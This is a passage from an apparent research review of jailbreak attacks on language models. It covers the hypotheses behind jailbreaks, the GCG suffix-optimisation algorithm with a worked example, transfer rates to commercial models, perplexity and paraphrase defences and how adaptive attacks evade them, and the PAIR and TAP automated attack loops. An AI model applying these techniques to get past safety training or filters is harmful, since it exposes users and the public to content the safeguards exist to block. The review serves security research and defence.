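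This is a good reason to expect some conflict at any model size, but the formula does not show how serious it will be. Developers can change the weights or give a larger reward for refusing. A more capable model may also be better at recognising the few cases in which it should refuse even when told not to. In Wei and colleagues' results, refusal suppression worked almost as well on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but all four popular role-play prompts did worse, with one falling from 66% to zero. These results do not show whether size or better safety training made the difference.

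According to the mismatched generalisation argument, each new ability a larger model gains gives attackers another possible way to express a request. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, gave unclear replies to 91% of the Base64 requests and failed the encoded control question, apparently because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it, and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. The strongest combinations also used Base64, and they almost never worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

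Later evidence supports the claim about abilities. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on models made by their employer, Anthropic. They measured how much accuracy each model lost on multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The loss of quality that Souly and colleagues found therefore offers less protection as models improve, although performance still fell more on tasks that need a lot of reasoning than on those that mainly need recall.

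These results do not show that safety training falls behind as abilities grow, because Zhu and colleagues measured how well the models answered, not how the chance of a refusal changed with size. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found no substantial improvement in how far safety training generalised as open models grew, but the comparison included models as close in size as Llama 2 7B and 13B. The original claim is also about scale alone, so developers who extend safety training to encoded requests as their models grow might avoid the problem, at least for the encodings they think of.

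As a remedy, Wei and colleagues propose "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Suppose a company uses a small model to filter messages to and from a large one. If the large model can read Base64 and the small one cannot, encoded requests and replies may pass through because the filter cannot interpret them. People who check replies by hand have the same difficulty with text they cannot read.

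Base64 is a poor example of why parity would be necessary, because a developer could decode it with a few lines of ordinary code before running a simple filter. The argument is stronger for disguises that nobody has anticipated. In one attack, the researchers asked the target model to rewrite a request in a form that it could later reconstruct, and then to answer the rewritten version. Claude v1.3 sometimes chose Base64 without being told to, and GPT-4 once translated the request into Spanish and replaced letters with similar-looking symbols. No one can list in advance every code that a capable model might invent, so a filter may need similar abilities to recognise them.

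Even if parity is necessary, it would not be enough. A filter as capable as GPT-4 could understand more of attackers' disguised requests, but if developers built it the same way as GPT-4, attackers might exploit competing objectives in the filter too. Wei and colleagues expected attackers to use models to defeat the models' own safety mechanisms. They suggested that developers might have to teach human values from the start of pretraining, instead of adding them afterwards, to resolve competing objectives fully.

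### Explanation or description?

All of the evidence in *Jailbroken* comes from models' responses to prompts, but both hypotheses concern causes that the researchers could not observe. The mismatched generalisation hypothesis depends on what was in the safety training data, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not published. The competing objectives hypothesis depends on how training balanced several goals inside the model. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly because the models were closed, and they called for open copies of safety-trained models that others could study in detail.

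The paper's strongest attacks also make the two causes hard to separate, because they combine techniques from both categories. Their high success rates show that the categories were useful for designing attacks, but not how much each mechanism contributed. The ablations are better evidence of that, though they cover only a few attacks, and the Base64 ablation suggests that both mechanisms played a part.

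Researchers have since disagreed about which attacks belong in which category. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) counts attacks in which someone with access to the model's output writes an affirmative opening directly into the reply as mismatched generalisation. Prefix injection aims for the same effect through an instruction, but it is Wei and colleagues' first example of competing objectives. The taxonomy also adds a third category, lack of robustness, for attacks that exploit a model's sensitivity to small changes in the input, and it includes optimised suffixes there. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) instead defines competing-objectives attacks as searches for tokens that make a harmful target reply most probable, which would include optimised suffixes. *Speak Out of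 Turn* (2024) attributes attacks spread over several turns of conversation to both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Either hypothesis can explain almost any successful jailbreak after the fact. Prefix injection, for example, may work because following instructions outweighs safety, or because the safety training contained too few requests that dictate how the response must begin. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes to test mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist individually, on the theory that the combination goes beyond anything in its safety training. But a combined prompt usually contains more instructions too, so competing objectives could explain its success equally well.

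A more informative test would be to add examples of an attack to the safety training and measure how the model changes. If the attack works because the training didn't cover it, suitable examples should stop it without making the model much less helpful. If it works because the model's goals conflict, the examples should reduce harmful answers but make the model somewhat worse at its other goals. Claude's role-play results look like a conflict, because the model refused harmful requests but also failed to answer a harmless one. The same results could also occur if the training examples were all harmful, because they wouldn't have taught the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right without access to the training data.

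The two categories have nevertheless lasted. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of attacks on text and image models, presents them as the mechanisms behind jailbreaks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still uses them to sort the attacks its method is meant to detect. Peláez-González and colleagues are more cautious, calling them a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers do not yet understand well. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) said that researchers still needed to understand how types of attack differ in their effects inside a model. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) found signs that different attacks rely on different features.

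Wei and colleagues presented their work as an early exploration. They left open whether researchers could identify what safety training changes inside a model, and whether multi-round conversations would make jailbreaks more effective. They also asked whether attackers with white-box access could devise stronger jailbreaks, and whether programs could discover and patch black-box jailbreaks.

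## July 2023: optimising a suffix token by token

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger text optimiser would find strings of ordinary tokens that defeat safety training. A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an optimiser that found such strings. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both papers. The optimiser, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the user's request unchanged and searches for a string of 20 tokens to put after it.

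### What the search tries to achieve

GCG tries to make a chosen opening more likely. For Wei and colleagues' stop-sign question, the target might be "Sure, here are tools that would cut down a stop sign". The search then looks for the suffix with the lowest loss:

L(suffix) = −log p(target opening | request, suffix)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to begin its response with the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. As in Carlini and colleagues' tests, calculating the loss takes only one forward pass.

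Zou and colleagues targeted an agreeable opening rather than a complete harmful answer because a question has many possible answers, and the model may be unlikely to give the particular one the attacker wrote. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted suffixes that would work on many. Like Wei and colleagues' prefix injection, GCG relies on the model to continue from the opening to an answer, but it gets the opening by changing tokens in the suffix, whereas prefix injection asks for it.

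A target can also be too short. If it were only "Sure", a suffix could succeed by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke instead. The target therefore repeats the request. Even so, a low loss does not guarantee an answer, since the model may write the whole opening and then refuse.

### One step of the search

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps, far too many to test them all. GCG instead uses the gradient to estimate how each swap would change the loss, as HotFlip did, and shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position. From the resulting 5,120 swaps, it picks 512 at random, runs the model on each new suffix to find its true loss, and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. Zou and colleagues ran 500 such steps, testing about 256,000 suffixes in total.

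A small example with invented numbers shows why the program needs both the estimates and the tests. Suppose the vocabulary has four meaningless tokens and the suffix has two positions. The current suffix is "blim dorv", which gives the target opening a probability of 0.10 and therefore a loss of 2.30. The gradient gives these estimated changes in the loss:

| New token | In position 1 | In position 2 |
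|---|---|---|
| blim | current token | −0.9 |
| dorv | −0.4 | current token |
| kesp | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| zun | +0.3 | −0.7 |

If the program shortlists two tokens per position, it keeps "kesp" and "dorv" for the first and "blim" and "zun" for the second. It then runs the model on all four resulting suffixes.

| Suffix | Estimated loss | True loss | True probability of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
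| kesp dorv | 0.80 | 2.53 | 0.08 |
| dorv dorv | 1.90 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| blim blim | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| blim zun | 1.60 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

The swap with the best estimate, "kesp" in position 1, would actually make the target less likely, because gradients predict such large changes poorly. Of the four combinations tested, "blim blim" is the best, so the program keeps it. It then calculates new gradients, because the effect of a token in one position depends on the token in the other.

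### The difference from AutoPrompt

GCG keeps AutoPrompt's two-stage search but compares swaps at every position, whereas AutoPrompt picks one position in advance. In the example, a program that had picked position 1 would have chosen "dorv dorv" from the shortlist and raised the probability only from 0.10 to 0.12.

Zou and colleagues compared the two methods using the same suffix length, number of steps and number of tests per step. They also tried PEZ and GBDA, which optimise continuous values. The hardest task was to make a model output an exact harmful string, averaging 16 tokens. In the other two tasks, any reasonable attempt to comply with a harmful request counted as a success. For one of these, they optimised the suffix for a single request, and for the other, they optimised it on 25 requests and then tested it on 100 new ones.

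| Task | Model | PEZ | GBDA | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Vicuna 7B | 0% | 0% | 25% | 88% |
| Exact string | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| One request, its own suffix | Vicuna 7B | 11% | 4% | 95% | 99% |
| One request, its own suffix | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 0% | 45% | 56% |
| New requests, shared suffix | Vicuna 7B | 3% | 6% | 98% | 98% |
| New requests, shared suffix | Llama 2 7B Chat | 1% | 0% | 35% | 84% |

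AutoPrompt got Vicuna to answer almost as many requests as GCG did, so its search was strong enough to jailbreak a weakly protected chat model. GCG's search over all suffix positions made more difference when eliciting exact strings and when attacking Llama 2, which was harder to jailbreak. The exact-string results are the most trustworthy in the table because checking them requires no judgement about what counts as compliance.

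### One suffix for many requests

GCG looks for a suffix that works on many requests by adding up their losses and choosing swaps that reduce the total. It starts with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than optimising for every request from the start. They call the result a universal suffix, although it may fail on many requests.

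Oddly, a shared suffix succeeded on 84% of new requests on Llama 2, while suffixes made for individual requests succeeded on 56%. Chance may explain part of this gap. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the shared-suffix experiment three times per model with the same settings. On Llama 2, their best suffix succeeded on 59.7% of new requests and the average was 38.0%. On Vicuna, the figures were 93.3% and 75.8%. A single run of GCG is therefore not enough to tell how well the method usually works.

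A suffix can also be somewhat universal without anyone optimising it to be. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,200 suffixes, each optimised for a single request on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. It reports that most also worked on other requests, but their strength varied widely.

### Transfer to commercial models

To make suffixes that would transfer, Zou and colleagues added up losses across models as well as requests. They optimised two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then sent 388 new requests to five commercial models. The table also includes results for the three suffixes joined into one string, and for trying all four strings and counting a success if any worked.

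| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request plus "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
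| Any of the four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's introduction gives a single success rate of "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although their rates differed widely. The rates in the last row are also based on several attempts. PaLM-2, a Google model, was given the most attempts, because the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied.

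The 2.1% rate for Claude 2 is about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues point out that the model never complied without a suffix, but the attack still failed on nearly every request. In another example, they got Claude 2 to comply by first playing a word game that replaced key terms in the request. A person designed that step, so the example does not show that the suffix transferred well on its own.

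The attacks may have succeeded more often on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Earlier research on image models had found that attacks transfer better when one model has learned from another's outputs. Zou and colleagues therefore warned against concluding that newer models were more robust just because GPT-4 and Claude 2 resisted more often. They suggested testing the explanation by training similar imitations of GPT-4 and Claude and checking whether transfer improved.

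Optimising a suffix for longer did not always make it transfer better to other models. In the run on four models, transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on those models did not rise again. The suffix was apparently becoming too specific to them.

### Counting a missing refusal as a success

Zou and colleagues define success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and say that judging this may require a human. But according to Meade and colleagues, Zou's team measured success by checking whether a reply contained any phrase from a list typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This check is easy to run and repeatable, but it counts a garbled or irrelevant reply as a success if it contains none of the phrases. It can also count a harmful answer as a refusal because the answer mentions that something is illegal.

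Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same attacks first by checking responses for a list of refusal phrases and then with GPT-4o as a judge. The success rate fell from 93.3% to 62.6% on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 68.7% to 39.9% on Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-4o may make mistakes too, but gaps of about 30 points suggest that the phrase list seriously overstates success on these models.

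GCG still did well on some models under stricter scoring. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers. Shared GCG suffixes succeeded on 81.2% of new requests on Starling, 84.4% on Mistral and 69.4% on OpenChat, three open models with about 7 billion parameters. On Llama 2, they succeeded on only 19.5%, compared with the original 84%. The requests also differed, so stricter scoring may not explain the whole drop. The 88% for exact strings on Vicuna is unaffected, because that test did not use a phrase list.

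### Replications of transfer

In their main experiments, Meade and colleagues tested suffixes on 13 open models. They optimised three suffixes on each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco models that had worked for Zou and colleagues, then used Llama-Guard, a classifier from Meta, to measure how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful replies. The average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco 7B. Transfer was unreliable even within a model family, as suffixes optimised on Llama 2 7B failed on the 13B version and vice versa.

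These findings are consistent with the original measurements. When Meade and colleagues copied the original setup, including the refusal phrases, they got similar results on the four open models they checked. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had shown their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, so developers may have changed their models since then. The evidence from open models is more useful because their weights stay the same, and it shows that transfer happens between some models but an attacker cannot count on it.

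Suffixes can transfer much better between a different pair of models. *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that suffixes optimised on Vicuna succeeded on Mistral for 51% of requests when each was optimised for a single request, and 88% when optimised on many. Mistral was not one of Meade and colleagues' 13 models, and this experiment used refusal phrases to measure success.

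Meade and colleagues think the type of safety training explains much of the variation. The models that resisted best had learned from preferences between replies, while the vulnerable ones had mostly learned by imitating example replies. One model trained by imitation had 2,000 safety demonstrations in its training data. It gave harmful replies to only 2.1% of requests on average across five test sets, yet suffixes optimised on other models transferred to it readily. A low rate of harmful replies to ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to an optimised attack.

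The resistant models may also have been less secure than they looked. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, when some searches on these models had found no working suffix, and noted that effective suffixes might still exist. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, later measured success rates on Llama 2 7B of 36% for GCG and 82% for a gradient-free search that also used a hand-written template. Much of the model's apparent resistance was therefore specific to GCG.

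### The comparison with image models

Zou and colleagues thought their results repeated what had happened in computer vision. After a decade of research on adversarial images, attacks still worked on modern systems, and developers almost never used the best defences. Those defences needed a lot of computation, made models less accurate on ordinary images, and usually stopped only a narrow type of attack. Programs meant to detect adversarial images had failed too, because attackers could optimise against the detector and the model together. The researchers suggested that developers consider fundamentally different approaches instead of trying to repair models that can already produce harmful content.

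The comparison is a reasonable warning, but it assumes that attacking text will become as easy as attacking images. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) questioned that assumption two months later in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. An image attack may need only one gradient calculation, whereas the GCG attack they studied ran models 513,000 times. They put the difference in computation at five to six orders of magnitude. A defence that further increases the computation needed for the search could therefore be useful for language models, even though similar defences had failed for images.

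Because GCG could take hours to find a single suffix, it is also hard to use the standard defence from computer vision, which is to generate new attacks throughout training and teach the model to handle them. Jain and colleagues instead mixed harmful prompts written by people into the training data, and GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

### Filtering out improbable text

GCG usually produces gibberish, which a language model can detect by calculating perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. For a text of n tokens,

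log(perplexity) = −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

Perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 0.0001. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt above a chosen threshold. An attacker might hide a short suffix in a long, ordinary message to lower the prompt's overall perplexity. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which checks the text in pieces of ten tokens and blocks the prompt if any piece exceeds the threshold. They set each threshold just high enough to let through all the original harmful requests without suffixes.

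The plain filter caught every GCG prompt on four of the five models tested and 99% on the fifth. The windowed filter caught every prompt on all five. Both filters also blocked ordinary instructions, an average of about 6% across models with the plain version and 9% with the windowed one. The windowed filter blocked 16% when Guanaco calculated the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject about one in ten harmless prompts, and suggested using the filter to decide which prompts needed further checks.

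They then let the attacker adapt by adding perplexity to the loss:

L = (1 − α) × L(target) + α × L(perplexity)

α sets the weight given to making the suffix look like ordinary text. With α at 0.1, nearly all the suffixes passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. As α increased, the attack's success rate soon fell below that of the harmful requests sent without a suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. It was still difficult to use GCG to break the model and evade the filter at once, which is quite different from the experience with image models.

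Boreiko and colleagues argued that these weak adaptive attacks had created a false sense of security. They kept GCG's loss but limited its shortlist to swaps that would pass the filter. The suffix had to stay below the filter's threshold, but making it more natural than that brought no further benefit. Their filter used word-pair statistics from a trillion tokens of text instead of a language model. Averaged over ten models, GCG succeeded on 28% of requests with no filter and 24% when adapted to this filter.

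However, they set their filter to let through 99.9% of ordinary text, which made it more lenient than Jain and colleagues'. The two results suggest a trade-off. An adapted GCG can easily get past a filter that rarely blocks ordinary text, while the stricter filters that hindered it blocked several per cent of harmless prompts.

GCG's suffixes also depend on their exact tokens, so paraphrasing the prompt can be another defence. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before passing it to Vicuna, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. Paraphrasing also made answers to ordinary instructions 10% to 15% worse, depending on the model. An attacker with the paraphraser's weights might get around this defence, since the researchers used GCG to find a prompt that made a paraphrasing model output a chosen adversarial string. That would be much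 harder if the paraphraser's weights and instructions were secret.

### GCG as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues soon improved the method. They found that the first token of the target was the hardest to make likely, although the loss gives every token equal weight. They searched first for a suffix that would produce only that token, then continued with the full target. With the total kept at 500 steps, this doubled the success rate on new requests to Llama 2, from 19.5% to 39.0%. Other variants test fewer candidates or change several tokens at once.

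The original version is now a weak attack on many newer models. In Boreiko and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 9% of requests on Llama 3 8B and 10% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 95% and 97% for the gradient-free search. Tan and colleagues reported success rates of 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 12.3% on requests for harmful code. They concluded that larger models are harder to attack, but they tested only three models, each from a different developer, so differences in training could explain the pattern. They also tested 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, less than a tenth of the original total.

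Papers still use GCG because it is well known and its code is public. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) applied it to LLaDA, which does not write text strictly from left to right. Suffixes mostly failed, but tokens placed before the request did better. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) also compared the two positions, on models that write from left to right.

*INFUSE*, a prompt injection benchmark from October 2026, included GCG suffixes as one of its standard ways to disguise planted instructions. The suffixes came from a search on Llama 3 8B that ran for 200 steps with 32 candidates each. This is about 6,400 tests, one-fortieth of the number in the original single-model experiments. A system that resists these suffixes may still be vulnerable to a full GCG search, and a new attack that beats them might not beat a full search.

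## Late 2023: attack loops run by a second language model

GCG needs the weights of some model, and its suffixes are usually gibberish that a perplexity filter can catch. Between September and December 2023, three research teams published attacks that avoid both problems. In each attack, a language model writes readable messages, which the target receives as ordinary user input. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the October attack, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). Unless another source is named, the PAIR results given here come from the paper's July 2024 revision.

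### How PAIR works

PAIR has an attacker that writes a prompt, a target that replies, and a judge that decides whether the reply achieves the attacker's goal. If the reply fails, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker's conversation history and asks for a new prompt. The cycle stops after a success or a set number of rounds. Perez and colleagues used the same three roles in their 2022 experiments but did not revise failed prompts in this way.

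The attacker's instructions state the goal and give example prompts, with reasons they might succeed. They also recommend one of three strategies: role play, logical argument or appeal to authority. Before each new prompt, the attacker writes a short assessment of the target's last reply and what to change. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, without this history, so each prompt has to work on its own.

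In an invented example with a harmless goal, a developer tells the target that the secret colour is teal and instructs it never to name the colour. The attacker tries to make the target name it.

In the first round, the attacker has no earlier replies to work from and writes as a decorator who needs the colour to order paint. The target replies that it may not name the colour, and the judge's verdict is "no". In the second round, the attacker infers that the target recognised a direct question, so it requests a short story about someone painting a door in the secret colour. The target writes the story but calls the paint "the secret shade" throughout, and the verdict is again "no". In the third round, the attacker infers that the target will write about the colour and avoids only the word, so it requests a story in which the painter reads the label on the tin aloud. The target, which has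 no record of the first story, writes a new one in which the painter reads out "teal". The judge's verdict is "yes", and the loop ends.

The attacker could detect that the second attempt came closer because it had the text of the replies. The first two verdicts were identical, so a program given only the verdicts could not have detected the improvement.

### Many short searches

Chao and colleagues run several of these conversations, which they call streams, in parallel. With N streams of up to K rounds each, PAIR sends the target at most N × K queries per request. They use 30 streams of three rounds each, for a limit of 90 queries.

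"Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" uses many short streams because, in tests of up to twelve rounds, the first or second query was the most likely to succeed and later rounds added less and less. When streams ran for more than 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker became stuck in a loop.

A stream that succeeds on its first query has used no feedback. Much of PAIR's success therefore seems to come from trying many different opening prompts, and less from refining them. Two further tests used Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker and Vicuna 13B as the target. Removing the examples from the attacker's instructions cut the success rate from 93% to 76%, and removing the written assessment cut it to 87%. The second drop is hard to interpret, since the same pair of models scored 88% in the main results with nothing removed. Neither test removed the target's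 replies from the history, which would have measured feedback's contribution more directly.

The choice of strategy mattered more, with role play alone accounting for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna. The automated attacker therefore did best with the tactic ChatGPT users had been sharing since late 2022.

More capable models were not necessarily better attackers. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 69% of requests as the attacker, compared with 78% for Vicuna and 88% for Mixtral. Chao and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 has more safety training, which may make it less likely to write attacks, and its output is harder to keep in the required format. With an open model, the program can help with this by writing the first few characters of the output and letting the model continue.

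### Choosing a judge

The judge determines when PAIR stops and whether the result counts as a success, so its errors affect both the search and the score. To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks. They then compared six automated judges with the experts' majority votes.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Failures counted as successes | Successes missed |
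|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| List of refusal phrases used for GCG | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but the researchers chose Llama Guard because they would rather miss some successful jailbreaks than count harmless replies as jailbreaks, and because they wanted an open model so that others could reproduce the results. They describe Llama Guard's false alarm rate as the lowest, but at 7% it was the same as GPT-4 Turbo's and higher than the BERT classifier's 4%. The sample had only about 50 failed jailbreaks, so the gap between 4% and 7% is one or two replies. BERT also missed about three-quarters of the successful jailbreaks, which is a good reason to reject it.

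PAIR stops at the first reply judged a success, so the chance of ending on a false alarm grows with each attempt. If Llama Guard wrongly accepted 7% of failures, independently, a search of 90 queries would almost always end in a success, real or false. In practice the rate must be much lower for plain refusals. PAIR scored 0% on Claude 2.1 across 100 requests, so Llama Guard accepted none of roughly 9,000 replies. The risk is greater with a target that often gives borderline answers.

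Missed successes distort the score less, because the loop continues and may find a reply that the judge accepts, but they make the search look slower than it was.

### Results on seven models

The main test used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark released in 2024. Chao and colleagues also tried ten of the most successful templates from jailbreakchat.com. The last column gives the average success rate of a single template.

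| Target | PAIR | Average queries when PAIR succeeded | Shared templates, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4% | 56.0 | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none succeeded | 0% |

PAIR did better than the templates partly because it had up to 90 attempts per request, while each template had one. But the researchers had picked the ten templates for their success. The templates' 3% success rate on GPT-4 also suggests that OpenAI had largely blocked popular prompts by then, whereas PAIR could write new ones.

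Chao and colleagues attribute the low rates on Llama 2 and the Claude models to extensive safety training, but these models might still be vulnerable to a different attack. In a separate test on Llama 2, which used 50 requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou's team had assembled for GCG, PAIR succeeded on 10% and GCG on 54%. On the JailbreakBench requests, however, GCG succeeded on only 2%.

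Readable prompts also passed a perplexity filter more easily. The filter cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 88% to 81% and GCG's from 56% to 3%. It was more effective against PAIR on GPT-3.5, where the success rate fell from 51% to 17%. A second defence, SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to copies of the prompt, cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna to 39% and GCG's to 5%. In both tests the researchers found the prompts on an undefended model and then sent them to a defended one. A loop run directly against the defended model could have adapted to that model's replies.

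### What a query costs

PAIR could make up to 90 queries per request, while GCG had its usual 256,000 evaluations in the same comparison. Chao and colleagues claim that PAIR succeeds within twenty queries, a more than 250-fold improvement over GCG, but their figures support several different ratios.

| Figures compared | GCG | PAIR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limits per request | 256,000 | 90 | 2,844 |
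| GCG's full search and PAIR's average success on Vicuna | 256,000 | 10.0 | 25,600 |
| Both figures for Vicuna in the AdvBench test | 5,120 | 11.9 | 430 |
| GCG's AdvBench figure and "twenty queries" | 5,120 | 20 | 256 |

The "250-fold" claim probably comes from the last row. The figure of 5,120 is puzzling because GCG's usual search is fifty times as long. *Tree of Attacks*, published by another team two months after PAIR, repeats the GCG success rates for Vicuna and Llama 2 and credits them to the PAIR paper, but gives the number of queries as 256,000. Dividing 256,000 by the 50 requests in the AdvBench test gives 5,120, so someone may have divided the queries for a single search among all the requests. If so, the 250-fold claim understates the difference in queries per request.

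PAIR's average query counts also leave out failures. On GPT-4, its 48 successes took about 1,140 queries, at an average of 23.7 each, and its 52 failures took another 4,680, at 90 each. That is about 121 queries per success. The same calculation gives 22 on Vicuna and more than 2,200 on Llama 2. GCG succeeded in 56 of 100 full searches on Vicuna, using about 457,000 evaluations per success. PAIR is far more efficient by this measure, if one query is treated as equal to one evaluation.

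A GCG evaluation and a PAIR query take different amounts of computation. A GCG evaluation is a single forward run, in which the model writes nothing. For each PAIR query, the target writes a reply of up to 150 tokens, which takes up to 150 forward runs in sequence. At that rate, 90 queries take up to 13,500 runs of the target, about one-nineteenth of GCG's 256,000. This comparison is rough because it ignores the work of the attacker and the judge and treats all forward runs as equal, although a model that stores its earlier calculations can produce each new token with less computation than it needs to process a whole prompt.

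PAIR took an average of 34 seconds to find a jailbreak on Vicuna, while GCG took 1.8 hours, about 190 times as long. PAIR needed 366 megabytes of ordinary memory and cost less than three cents per request, while GCG needed 72 gigabytes on a specialised processor. PAIR's memory figure covers only the attacker's own machine, because its models ran on other companies' servers. The three cents is what those companies charged, which is still the relevant cost for attackers without the hardware to run the models themselves.

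PAIR also exposes more of its search to the target's provider than GCG does. GCG tests its candidates on the attacker's own copy of a model, so the provider sees only the finished prompt. PAIR sends its failed attempts to the target too, so the provider could notice dozens of reworded versions of one forbidden request arriving in quick succession.

An attacker can also reuse one of GCG's shared suffixes, and each time it works again, the average computation per request falls. PAIR starts a new search for every request. For a single request to a closed model, PAIR clearly takes less computation. An attacker with thousands of requests might do better with a shared suffix, but only if it transfers to the target.

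That condition often fails. Of the GCG prompts that worked on Vicuna, 57% also worked on GPT-3.5, but only 4% worked on GPT-4 and 4% on Gemini Pro. For PAIR's prompts, the figures were 52%, 27% and 25%. Chao and colleagues think readable prompts transfer better because they exploit weaknesses that models share through similar training data. *Tree of Attacks* reports even less transfer for GCG, with 4 of 50 prompts working on an earlier version of GPT-3.5 and none on GPT-4. It suggests that developers may have updated their models to resist GCG.

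### Tree of Attacks: branching and pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, built on PAIR. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), replaces separate streams with a branching search that concentrates on the most promising prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes four new versions of every prompt still in play, using the history of the attempts that led to it.
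2. An evaluator, which is another language model, discards versions that no longer ask for the original information.
3. The target replies to the remaining prompts and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a success and ends the search.
4. If none succeeds, the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

The second step deals with a common error. An attacker told to find a wording that the target will accept may drift into asking for something harmless. Mehrotra and colleagues illustrate this with the stop sign from *Jailbroken*. Asking how a criminal would cut down the sign stays on topic, while asking how to fix a fallen one does not. The target might answer the second question, but the answer would be useless to the attacker, so TAP discards the question to save a query.

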